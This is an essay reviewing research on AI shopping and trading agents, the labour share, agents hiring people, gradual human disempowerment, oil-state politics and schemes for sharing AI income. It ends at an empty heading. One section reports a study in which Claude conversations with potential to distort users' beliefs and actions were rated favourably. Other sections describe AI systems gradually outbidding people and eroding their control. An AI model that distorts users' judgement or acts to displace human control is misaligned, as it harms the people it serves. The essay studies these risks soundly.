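# Can Automated Markets Be Designed to Keep People Economically Relevant?

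## AI agents, markets and the labour share

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and acts for someone over many steps. Agents can search for goods, negotiate, buy and sell, often faster and more cheaply than people. If agents spread, people may lose earnings because employers and customers need less of their work. They may also lose their role in economic decisions because agents decide before people can. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how large either loss will be and whether anyone should try to prevent it. But people write the rules of markets, and different rules might keep more people earning and making decisions.

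### One purchase, made twice

A buyer with $100 to spend wants a second-hand bicycle. She reads the listings and picks out a ten-year-old folding bike that needs some repair, priced at $75. She judges whether the repairs are worth the trouble, then offers $55. The seller counters with $65, and she has to decide whether to accept, push again or look elsewhere. She accepts, pays and collects the bike. The seller has made decisions too, such as what to ask and whether to wait for a better offer.

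*Project Deal* (2026) records negotiations between AI agents acting for people. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its own employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what bargaining style, and each then got an agent. One employee wanted a bicycle of any kind and an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent posted the request, and a seller's agent offered a folding bike at about $75. The buyer's agent cited the bike's condition and offered $55, and the two agreed on $65 without going back to their humans for approval.

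The employee chose what to ask for, but the agent decided which bike to pursue, whether its condition was acceptable, what to offer first and whether $65 was good enough. The seller no longer decided whether to hold out for a higher price. People came back only to hand over the goods. Had they come back sooner, they would have caught some mistakes, such as when one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

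An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Economists have long used the word for anyone who delegates to a lawyer, a manager or an estate agent. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, applies it both to shoppers who use an agent to buy and to businesses that use one to sell. No principal can spell out every wish in advance, so *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares an agent's instructions to a contract that leaves gaps. The gaps are wider for some tasks than for others. Shahidi and colleagues note that someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the schools. They therefore expect people to delegate simple choices more readily than complicated ones.

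In an automated market, agents or algorithms make most of the offers and acceptances. Such markets existed before today's AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of high-frequency share trading, where fairly simple algorithms respond to prices in fractions of a second. German petrol retailing, where Hadfield and Koh date the arrival of algorithmic pricing to 2017, is perhaps half automated by this definition, because software can set the price but a driver still decides whether to fill up.

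### How far agents trade on their own

AI agents bought very little in 2026, though far more than the year before. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025. If the 2026 total was similar, agents accounted for about one dollar in every 2,000.

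Agents' orders are growing quickly, however. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention firm's own network of merchants, put them that week at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The multiple is so large mainly because the starting level was close to zero. Agents' orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that the number of agents able to pay with Link, Stripe's digital wallet, rose from about 70 in September to about 200 by mid-October. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping a "three-month-old technology", which is a fair reason not to read too much into one weekend.

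Many more people consult AI about a purchase than let it make one. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend. Yet only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), which also describes a test that gives their caution some basis. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

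The companies that sell these services also keep the customer involved. Meta's assistant, Muse, asks the customer to approve each purchase in the chat when it pays through Link, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026). OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November, lets an agent complete a payment within limits the customer has set. A Muse customer can still refuse a particular bicycle at a particular price, while someone who has only set a limit has left that choice to the agent, much as the Anthropic employees did.

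Agents also pay for things such as data and computing time, but these payments are weaker evidence of an agent economy than some enthusiasts claim. The most widely used system for them is x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online resource in digital dollars when requesting it. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined every x402 payment from September 2025 to June 2026 on Base, the main blockchain in their study. They found 137 million payments worth $44 million, or about 32 cents each. But 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets in the same linked cluster. Some of those clusters may be legitimate platforms doing internal bookkeeping, but their internal payments are not evidence of independent customers.

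The remainder is hard to estimate. Ling and colleagues could trace only about $188,000 in payments to a service they could name, and they estimated that at most $20 million might be genuine. Inflating the number of payments costs almost nothing because the intermediaries that relay them also cover the transaction fees.

The strongest evidence that agents can trade without supervision is still the Anthropic experiment. In the only version of the market where people honoured the deals with real goods, agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants rated the deals as fair on average. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic adds that it does not think anyone should deploy agents without human approval of deals.

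### Income from work and income from property

If the bicycle buyer had paid a human broker to find the bike, the fee would have been pay for work. When she pays for an AI agent instead, some of the money still goes to the engineers who maintain it, but much of it goes to the owners of the software and of the computers it runs on. Economists call those computing resources compute and treat them as a kind of capital, like a machine or a building.

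A whole country's income divides along the same line. On one side are wages, salaries and other pay for work. On the other are profits, interest and rent, which people receive because they own something. The labour share is the fraction that goes to work:

labour share = income from work ÷ national income

Say a country earns $100 billion a year, of which $60 billion is pay for work. Its labour share is 60%. Now suppose that automation raises national income to $150 billion while pay rises to $66 billion. The labour share has dropped to 44%, although workers as a group earn 10% more than before. Owners' income has more than doubled, from $40 billion to $84 billion. If pay had fallen to $45 billion instead, the labour share would be 30% and workers would also earn less than before. So a falling labour share does not by itself mean falling pay, and anyone who worries about it has to say whether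 the problem is the smaller share or lower pay.

The measure has other limits. A self-employed plumber who owns a van and tools charges for both work and property in a single invoice, so statisticians have to estimate the split. The labour share also doesn't show who owns the property. The same 44% could occur in a country where a few families hold nearly all the capital or in one where every citizen holds an equal stake.

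### Skills, substitutes and complements

Workers earn different amounts partly because they bring different human capital, the skills and experience that make a person's work valuable. An estate agent, for example, may have spent twenty years learning what houses in one town sell for. Like other capital, human capital takes time and money to build and pays off later. But the agent cannot sell hers or leave it to her children, and it earns money only when somebody wants her work. If software can estimate house prices equally well for a few cents, her knowledge earns her less even though it is as good as before.

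A technology complements a worker if having more of it makes an extra hour of their work worth more, and substitutes for them if it makes that hour worth less. For a blocked sink, one of the household jobs that Shahidi and colleagues mention, an AI agent can diagnose the likely fault, order the part, choose a plumber and book the visit. The agent substitutes for the dispatcher who used to answer the phone, but it complements the plumber. If she used to manage four visits a day and now manages six, because she arrives with the right part and no longer spends the morning on calls, each hour of her work produces 50% more. Households may also call her about small repairs that were once too much bother to arrange. She may not keep this gain, however, because other plumbers with the same agents may compete the price down.

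Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to help people with particular tasks at first and then to take over whole tasks, while human effort moves towards judgement, oversight and relationships. They expect firms to later reorganise work around what agents can do. A worker whom agents help this year may therefore be competing with them in a few years. Economic models differ widely on how much of this will happen and how it would affect wages and the labour share.

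### Market design

Market design is the choice of rules for who may trade, when and how. In a saleroom auction, the auctioneer keeps going until nobody will raise the bid, which gives slow bidders time to reconsider. An eBay auction closes at a fixed time, so many bidders wait until the last few seconds to bid, and some use software to do it for them. This closing rule rewards speed, even if the object and the bidders are the same as in the saleroom. A website could remove the advantage of being fast by extending the deadline whenever a late bid came in.

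Agents make more kinds of market rules workable. Some market designs have gone unused because people would have to rank hundreds of options or bargain over small things. Shahidi and colleagues argue that such designs become practical with agents, which make it easier to find out what people want, hold them to their commitments and check who they are. Agents could also routinely handle negotiations that few people would bother with. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two holidaymakers whose agents both want the same accommodation on the same date. One agent gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency that agents use among themselves. The first agent then spends that currency on something its principal cares about more.

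The same freedom extends to rules about people. The approval step in Muse, which blocks each sale until a person agrees, is a small piece of market design. Meta and Stripe presumably adopted it to reassure customers and avoid disputes, and they could drop it once customers stop caring. A legislature or an exchange could impose a similar step for other reasons, including to keep people involved.

### Where the two literatures meet

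Two bodies of research bear on whether the rules of automated markets can keep people economically relevant, as earners and as participants in decisions, and on what would be given up to do so. They have developed mostly separately.

Economists who study automation ask how output, jobs and wages change when machines take over tasks. According to Hadfield and Koh, economists have largely treated AI as a tool that firms use in production. That approach suits questions about the labour share, but it is less useful for studying what happens when AI itself enters into contracts.

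Hadfield and Koh examine how AI agents might search, bargain, collude and set prices, and which legal institutions they would need, but leave the effects on labour markets and growth to others. Shahidi and colleagues ask who will want agents, who will supply them and how markets will change once agents are common. They consider the net effect on people's welfare still unknown. Tomašev and colleagues consider an economy in which agents produce value without human labour. They focus on permeability, the degree to which events in a market of agents affect the wider economy and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to arise by accident unless somebody designs it otherwise, and they think design will be hard because no single company or government controls the boundary between the two economies.

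The two subjects occasionally overlap. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart from the rest. In every stable outcome, the fast copiers take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This is a theoretical extreme that depends on buyers being unable to detect the faulty machines. But the harm comes from the market's failure to sort good machines from bad, which is the kind of failure that market designers try to fix.

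## What economic relevance means and what would make it a design goal

People who want humans to stay economically relevant may have any of four losses in mind. People might lose income, as an estate agent does when software can value houses as well as she can. They might lose decisions, as a bicycle buyer does when her AI agent haggles for her, even if their income is unaffected. Production might carry on without people, or people might own very little of what it yields. Earning, deciding, being needed and owning often go together today, which is perhaps why one phrase has covered them all. But people can lose one without losing the others, and a rule that protects one may do nothing for the rest.

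### Four meanings and their measures

A person is economically relevant when somebody pays for their work. For a country, the measure of economic relevance is either the labour share or the level of wages, which do not always move together.

AI agents may also make income figures harder to interpret. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxation, considers people whose AI agents act for them in earning a living. One agent may take on more work than its principal would have chosen, and another less. The two principals can then report the same income even though one is overworked and the other underemployed, and a tax change would affect their welfare differently.

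A person is a necessary participant when a transaction or a line of production cannot go ahead without them. The natural measure is the output that would disappear if people withdrew:

dependence on people = output lost when people withdraw ÷ output before they withdrew

Suppose a warehouse with 100 packers earns $1 million a week in shipping fees. If all the packers walk out and the warehouse can earn only $700,000 a week with its robots and managers, its dependence on packers is 30%. That figure would probably be lower two years later, after the company had bought more robots, so any such figure needs to specify how long the company has to adjust.

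Pay need not match this figure. If one packer leaves and the other 99 cover most of the work, the warehouse may lose only $500 a week, and the company has no reason to pay any one packer more than that. The 100 packers together are worth $300,000 a week to the company, but unless they bargain collectively, they may be paid no more than $50,000 of that.

A person decides a transaction when they can change its terms or stop it, and do so:

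share decided by people = value of proposed deals that a person could and did alter ÷ value of all proposed deals

Say a household's agent proposes $1,000 of purchases in a month, $700 of which need the householder's approval, and the householder changes or refuses $100 worth. By this measure the householder decided 10% of the spending, although the agent's maker could truthfully advertise that 70% of it needed the customer's approval. The measure underrates good agents, since a householder who reads every proposal carefully and finds nothing wrong counts as having decided none of the spending.

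It also ignores what the householder told the agent beforehand. In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat distinguishes agency, a principal's capacity to set goals and limits, from autonomy, an agent's independence in carrying them out. Donnat splits autonomy into eight functions, including planning, decision-making and execution, so an agent might plan freely but have to ask before it spends. The Anthropic employee who asked for a bicycle kept some agency, even though the agent haggled alone. But the employee asked for any kind of bicycle, and Donnat notes that agency and autonomy are harder to tell apart when the goal is vague and the agent makes its own plans. A fairer measure would credit people for instructions that changed what the agent bought.

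Finally, a person owns a claim on output when they have a right to part of it whether or not they work, for example through shares, land or a pension fund. This can be measured by how capital is distributed, such as the fraction held by the poorer half of the population. A claim on income does not always bring control. Someone with money in an index fund collects the returns, but the fund's managers usually cast the votes. An essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies the course of AI, discusses a stronger kind of ownership for a world in which robots do all the work: capital for every citizen, together with kill switches.

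### Hard cases

The four meanings give different verdicts on the same person.

| | Earning | Being needed | Deciding | Owning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver who clicks yes to everything | Yes | Only because the procedure demands a click | No | No |
| Shareholder who never works | No | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Live musician | Yes, though often little | Yes, for the concert | Yes | No |
| Fuel attendant whom the law requires | Yes | Only while the law stands | No | No |
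| Person whom an agent hires for an errand | Yes, if the requester pays | Yes, for the physical task | Only whether to accept | No |

A company may need a worker only because a rule requires one. For example, its purchasing agent may be unable to complete an order until an approver presses a button. Orders stop if the approver stays home, but if the company removed the button, the same orders would go out sooner. It therefore makes sense to measure dependence on people twice, once with the rule in force and once with it lifted.

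The approver does not decide anything either. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, rank the authority people delegate, from recommending, to taking reversible actions with approval, to acting directly. The purchasing agent formally needs approval, but in practice it acts directly. Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

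Where self-service is banned, fuel attendants do real physical work, but drivers could do it themselves, so lifting the ban would end drivers' dependence on attendants. In slides on the Bank of England's website, the economist Korinek lists laws, trust and implicit knowledge among the reasons human work may survive advanced AI. He separately lists the authenticity of human connection and human identity in sports and the arts as more fundamental reasons. A legislature could end the attendant's job by changing the law, but a musician's job lasts as long as audiences want to watch a person play.

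Still, an economy can need musicians for concerts and little else. A venue may find a replacement for one musician who cancels, but if every musician withdrew, live music would end and almost all other production would continue. Anyone who claims that people are needed should therefore say which product they are needed for and how much of the economy depends on it.

The company needs only the shareholder's money, and it would carry on unchanged if she sold her shares to someone else. She may still live very well. Gabriel (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, reviews studies of people without paid work, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. Their wellbeing depends on whether they chose to stop working, on whether they can get what work provides from other sources, such as volunteering or hobbies, and on social norms and safety nets. A dependent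 spouse may have the same income as the shareholder without owning any claim to it, and would be in a much weaker position if the marriage ended.

### When agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. An agent can search for workers, post a task and arrange payment through software, without anyone opening a browser. One account, named Clawdia, posted a task to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, which wrote that it needed a body, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

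Far more people signed up for such work than got any. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings visible on 20 February. The site reported 539,000 registered workers, about 45 for each of the 12,049 places on offer. Requesters had filled 0.8% of those places. The median price was $25 per worker.

Some requesters may have taken work without paying for it. Of 37 listings with the status "completed", 35 showed no filled places. One of the two researchers tested a listing for Instagram followers by following the page and sending in a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

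It is hard to tell how many of the requesters were AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings, or 33%, came through software channels. A person can use those channels too, and an agent can operate an ordinary browser, so the true number could be lower or higher. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, used labels instead. In a sample from 31 May, 72 of 779 tasks had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and 676 were labeled "human". All but one of the sample's listings came from RentAHuman. But the labels are close to useless. In February, all 99 listings that came through software channels were labeled "human", so workers could not tell whether a person or an agent was hiring them.

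The tasks fit the idea that agents need people for work the agents cannot do themselves. Nearly half of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample (48.5%) required action in the physical world, including 75% of those with an agent or bot label and 45% of those with a human label. However, the agent listings came from only 20 account names and many were for research fieldwork, so YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings, and the study covers only adverts, not completed jobs or pay.

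Workers had little say beyond accepting or declining. Workers on the site see the task but not its purpose. About 31% of the listings in May called for proof of the worker's identity, and 37% called for photographs. In February, one automated system posted seven tasks in which people had to phone a public library and send the answers to an address where software read them.

RentAHuman therefore shows that software can advertise for human help and needs it for some errands, but it does not yet show that agents will provide many people with a living. Two rival sites were nearly empty in May, and YeckehZaare found only four listings across both in August.

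### What a design goal requires

Inflation targeting is a useful model of a workable economic goal. The Bank of England has a 2% target, an interest rate it can use to influence inflation, and legal authority to set that rate. It also needs the public to tolerate more expensive mortgages when rates rise. Anyone who wants to design markets for economic relevance likewise needs a measurable target, a tool that affects it, a body with authority to use that tool, and a public that will keep accepting the drawbacks.

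The target is easiest to set for earning, because statisticians already publish wages and the labour share, as well as rougher figures for the distribution of wealth. Nobody can directly observe how much output would vanish if people withdrew. Strikes and public holidays give some idea, but they last for days, and we need to know what would happen over years. Deciding is measurable in principle because agents can record what they propose and what their principals change. But the companies that run the agents hold those records, so a regulator would need a right to inspect them. *Welfare-Opaque Income* recommends giving auditors similar access and asking people what they wanted their agents to do.

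Donnat lists six "gates" through which agents enter the human economy: legal recognition, finance, digital infrastructure, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as energy and compute, and the labour market. The people in charge of a gate can open it, close it or attach conditions. For example, a payment network could require a person's approval for payments above $50, and a jobs site could refuse listings from agents that do not identify themselves. The gates also affect one another. Donnat points out that access to finance matters far more if an agent can also earn its own money and buy compute. A control that works while the other gates are closed may therefore have much less effect once they open.

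Authority is a harder problem. Meta can keep the approval step in its assistant, but it cannot stop customers from moving to an assistant without one. A legislature can bind every company in its own country, but not those abroad. Donnat expects companies to give agents more autonomy to compete, while banks, platforms and other institutions come under pressure to let those agents in. These steps may each make sense for whoever takes them but together produce a result nobody wanted. Most countries also lack a body that manages the labour share of income as a central bank manages inflation.

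Human involvement adds proportionally more to the cost of a small transaction than a large one. Suppose a person whose time is worth $20 an hour takes one minute to approve a payment, which costs 33 cents. This adds about 0.15% to the average agent order that Forter recorded, $218, but more than doubles the cost of the average x402 payment that Ling and colleagues found, 32 cents. A rule requiring approval of every payment would probably last in shopping but fail in payments between machines. And people who accept the cost in the first year may no longer accept it in the tenth, if agents have improved and foreign competitors have dropped the approval step.

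### How a measure can improve while people lose ground

The law on fuel attendants meets all four requirements. Its target is an attendant at every station, its lever is a ban on self-service, a legislature has authority over it, and drivers pay slightly more for fuel. The law could fully meet its target and still do nothing for people's relevance as deciders or owners. Even for earning, the number of attendants is a poor measure if their pay keeps falling.

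The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. All the measures of relevance are vulnerable to this problem. For example, if a recession cuts a country's national income from $100 billion to $70 billion and workers' pay from $60 billion to $49 billion, the labour share rises from 60% to 70% even though workers earn 18% less.

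Dependence on people is even easier to fake. A factory could install a lock that stops every machine unless an employee types in a code each morning. Output would fall to zero if employees withdrew, even if typing the code were their only work. An agent's maker could raise the share of deals that people alter by having the agent propose inconvenient delivery times for customers to correct. A government could give every citizen nonvoting shares that most people sell within a month.

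There is evidence that customer satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people still control their agents. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A company that judged its agents by ratings alone could therefore see its ratings rise as its customers lost control.

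Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may also reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. They don't treat deference or the loss of a skill as harmful in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A goal of keeping people making decisions therefore needs some account of which decisions are worth keeping, since many people would fight for the right to choose their own home but few would for the right to choose their own printer paper.

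### Welfare and agency

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. They assess "agency and democratic empowerment" separately from "welfare and resilience", and also consider how feasible the policies are and how well they would hold up in different scenarios.

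Welfare is, roughly, how well people live and how well they can withstand a shock. Agency is how much say they have over their own lives and the rules they live under. This is broader than in Donnat's work, where agency concerns a principal's control over an AI agent. A monthly payment to every citizen raises welfare but need not give recipients any influence over what companies produce or what AI agents may do. Seats on company boards would give workers influence without necessarily raising their income.

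A policy's rank can therefore depend on which of the two a government cares about more. Another Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 interventions and favours a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a threshold. Its stated aims are to protect consumers' welfare and spread the gains from technology. A negative income tax could do both in an economy where nobody needed human work and agents made nearly every decision. Someone who worries mainly about agency would want to know who could stop the payments, and whether the recipients could do anything about it.

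Of the four meanings of relevance, deciding is most clearly a matter of agency. Earning and owning contribute to welfare through income, and owning also contributes to agency if it brings control. Being needed guarantees neither welfare nor agency, as the badly paid packers show, but it may give people bargaining power. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether people could do without bargaining power.

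Welfare and agency also affect each other. In his slides, Korinek lists the distribution of "meaning & agency" as a concern alongside the distribution of income, and asks whether work should be mandatory. Compulsory work would keep people earning, and would look like a success if only jobs were counted. But Gabriel's review found that choice matters for people who have left work. Although the review doesn't cover people whom a government has made to stay in work, its finding is a reason to doubt that compulsory jobs would be as good for people as the jobs they replaced.

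## Whether people must be needed or only own a share

A shareholder who never works can live well even though companies need only her money. If everyone could live this way, it might not matter whether production still needed people. Some AI researchers think it would matter a great deal, because companies and governments serve people mostly while they depend on them. Others reply that people need only own part of the economy or receive regular payments from it.

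### Why being needed might matter

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case for the pessimistic view. They describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state in which no person or AI system ever seizes power. Leaving culture aside, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work.
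- AI can end that dependence.
- As it ends, the means by which people deliberately exert control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, grow weaker.
- When people lose influence over the economy, they find it harder to keep their influence over the state, and the reverse.
- So people can lose most of their influence even if nobody sets out to take it from them.

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate dependence. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it mainly to earn a living, so none of them has to care about the customer, and she can pay because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. As long as people do most of the buying and the work, companies have good reason to make what people want.

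Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed rulers to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators also depend on people, though to a lesser degree, because they need secret policemen, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know what to calculate and why, and AI can increasingly do both. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the compute, but a human expert takes years to train, and her employer must also comply with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, observes that economists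 now make fewer attempts to draw a fixed line around what machines can do. Even so, AI could take over most tasks and still leave a few that all the others depend on, and the people who did those would keep their leverage.

A strike works when the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, and a boycott works when the company wants the boycotters' money. Both lose force if people's work and spending become a small part of the economy. Voting depends less on economic importance, since a citizen with no income has as many votes as a billionaire. But officials must carry out the result of an election and, in the last resort, soldiers must refuse to help the loser stay in office. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could replace those officials and soldiers, produce laws too complex for voters to follow, and help governments stop protests before they start.

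Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend some of that money lobbying against any rule that would slow them down. Tobacco companies did this for decades, spending money to influence both governments and public opinion.

### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy around them is rich.

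Suppose a country's income rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Before the rise, people decided how to spend $95 billion, and now they decide how to spend $200 billion. AI systems direct the rest, mostly into more data centres and AI. If prices have not changed, people can buy more than twice as much as before, but their share of total spending has dropped from 95% to 20%.

Many people would take that trade, but the price of anything scarce depends on what everyone else can pay. If land goes to the highest bidder and everyone bids in proportion to income, people who could once afford 95% of the land can now afford only 20%. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could begin this way, as AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If serving AI systems paid better, companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. Food and heating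 could then become unaffordable while AI-made entertainment cost next to nothing.

All this assumes that no person would effectively control how AI systems spend money. If a few rich people directed the other $800 billion, the problem would be inequality, which is more familiar but could be just as bad for everyone else. *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the economist expects AI to increase economic inequality and fears that political inequality will grow with it.

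### Governments that live on oil

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of whether governments serve their citizens because they depend on them. A government with enough oil revenue needs less tax money from its citizens. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that live on taxes from AI profits to resemble one, with citizens who take less part in politics and rulers who can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

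The political scientist Michael Ross found evidence for this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Across 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil exports tended to have more authoritarian governments, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross found some support for the ideas that oil-rich governments keep the public quiet with low taxes and patronage, and that they spend more on repression.

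Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in other ways that affect their politics, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. Generally the countries did not, and many of the tests linked greater reliance to more democracy.

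Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect depends on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Once governments captured that money, oil did make a transition to democracy less likely. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil causes political harm when the revenue frees the government from needing its citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

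But this evidence is about autocracies that failed to become democracies, so it is less useful for judging whether an established democracy would decay. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one.

Oil states are also an imperfect guide to AI, which could leave citizens with either less leverage or more. Oil states still need soldiers, police officers and clerks, so people in a state that had automated those jobs could have less leverage than the citizens of any oil state. But a government usually controls the oil in its territory, while the profits from AI go first to companies, many of them in other countries. Most governments would have to tax or bargain for a share, and might still want their citizens' support in doing so.

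The Gulf monarchies show that people can have high welfare and little agency. Several give their citizens a comfortable living, partly through government jobs, but very little political power. Gabriel, whose review of life without paid work draws on Gulf states, counts state-provided employment among the things that can replace what people get from an ordinary job. Someone who cares only about welfare might see little to fear in Kuwait or Qatar.

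### Why people might resist

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment would be hard to stop even if people noticed it, because companies and countries that keep people in charge will lose ground to those that don't. They think limits on AI would mostly delay this. If some countries limited AI, the strongest economies might be those whose people had the least influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this picture too simple because all the feedback in it makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He does not deny that competition and lobbying could push people aside, but he thinks Kulveit and colleagues have left out the social mechanisms by which people interpret a new technology, fight over it and change its course.

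One of his examples is a bank run. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. People's response to AI will likewise depend on what they expect it to do, and they may act long before it does those things. Movements against AI may form and provoke countermovements, and countries may adopt AI at different speeds. People who feel that they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back, which psychologists call reactance.

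Politicians have already begun to respond. ZNetwork's *AI populism could redeem the AI transition* reports that California's governor signed an order in May 2026 telling the state to explore worker ownership and grants of capital to every citizen. It also reports that people as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are interested in related ideas. These are small steps, since an order to explore a policy takes nothing from anybody, but they are evidence against the view that society won't react at all.

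Jedlička's objection substantially weakens the claim that people will drift into powerlessness by default, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. He expects a wider range of futures, some with serious social conflict, and does not show that the people who resist would win. Their best chance would come early, because workers can strike and taxpayers can make demands more easily while employers and governments still need them.

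### Ways to share the income

Perhaps people could give up being needed if they had a secure claim on what the machines produced. Epoch AI ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that generates the income.

| Scheme | Who holds the capital | What each person receives | What control each person has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Gifts | None |
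| Universal basic income | Private owners | Regular cash from the government | A vote on who taxes and regulates the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Dividends or public services | A vote on who runs the state that owns the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Dividends on their own assets | A shareholder's vote, if the shares carry one |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen | Dividends on their own assets | Power to shut down particular machines |

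*Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) defines a basic income as a regular, unconditional cash payment to every citizen or resident. The government has to raise the money every year, and it may lose a company's taxes if the company moves abroad. A state fund or citizen that owns shares in the company still receives dividends after the move.

Norway already spends the returns from its sovereign wealth fund on public services, and Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its own fund. The Alaskan dividend has proved easy to cut. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, leaving $1,022 per resident, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Alaskans could vote, and most of them had jobs, but politicians who had to balance a budget still controlled the fund's returns.

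OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth from AI. Futurism objects that this would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The proposed fund would invest in diversified, long-term assets, which would reduce the losses from any one bust. But a fund with shares in few AI companies would miss much of the growth it was meant to share.

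Epoch AI offers three reasons why a government might give people capital rather than cash they could use to buy shares. People who grew up supporting themselves by work may save too little. Concentrated ownership could give a few people power over everyone else, and an individual saver has little reason to take that into account. Large investors can also get better terms, including access to private companies that small savers cannot buy into. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment.

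Kill switches are a deliberately extreme proposal. Citizens would own particular machines and could turn them off, withholding capital as strikers withhold labour. Epoch AI acknowledges the immense risks of building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure. Still, the proposal exposes a weakness in ordinary shares. If the dividends stop, shareholders cannot turn off the machines and can only go to court and hope that somebody enforces the judgment.

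### Whether welfare states are a precedent

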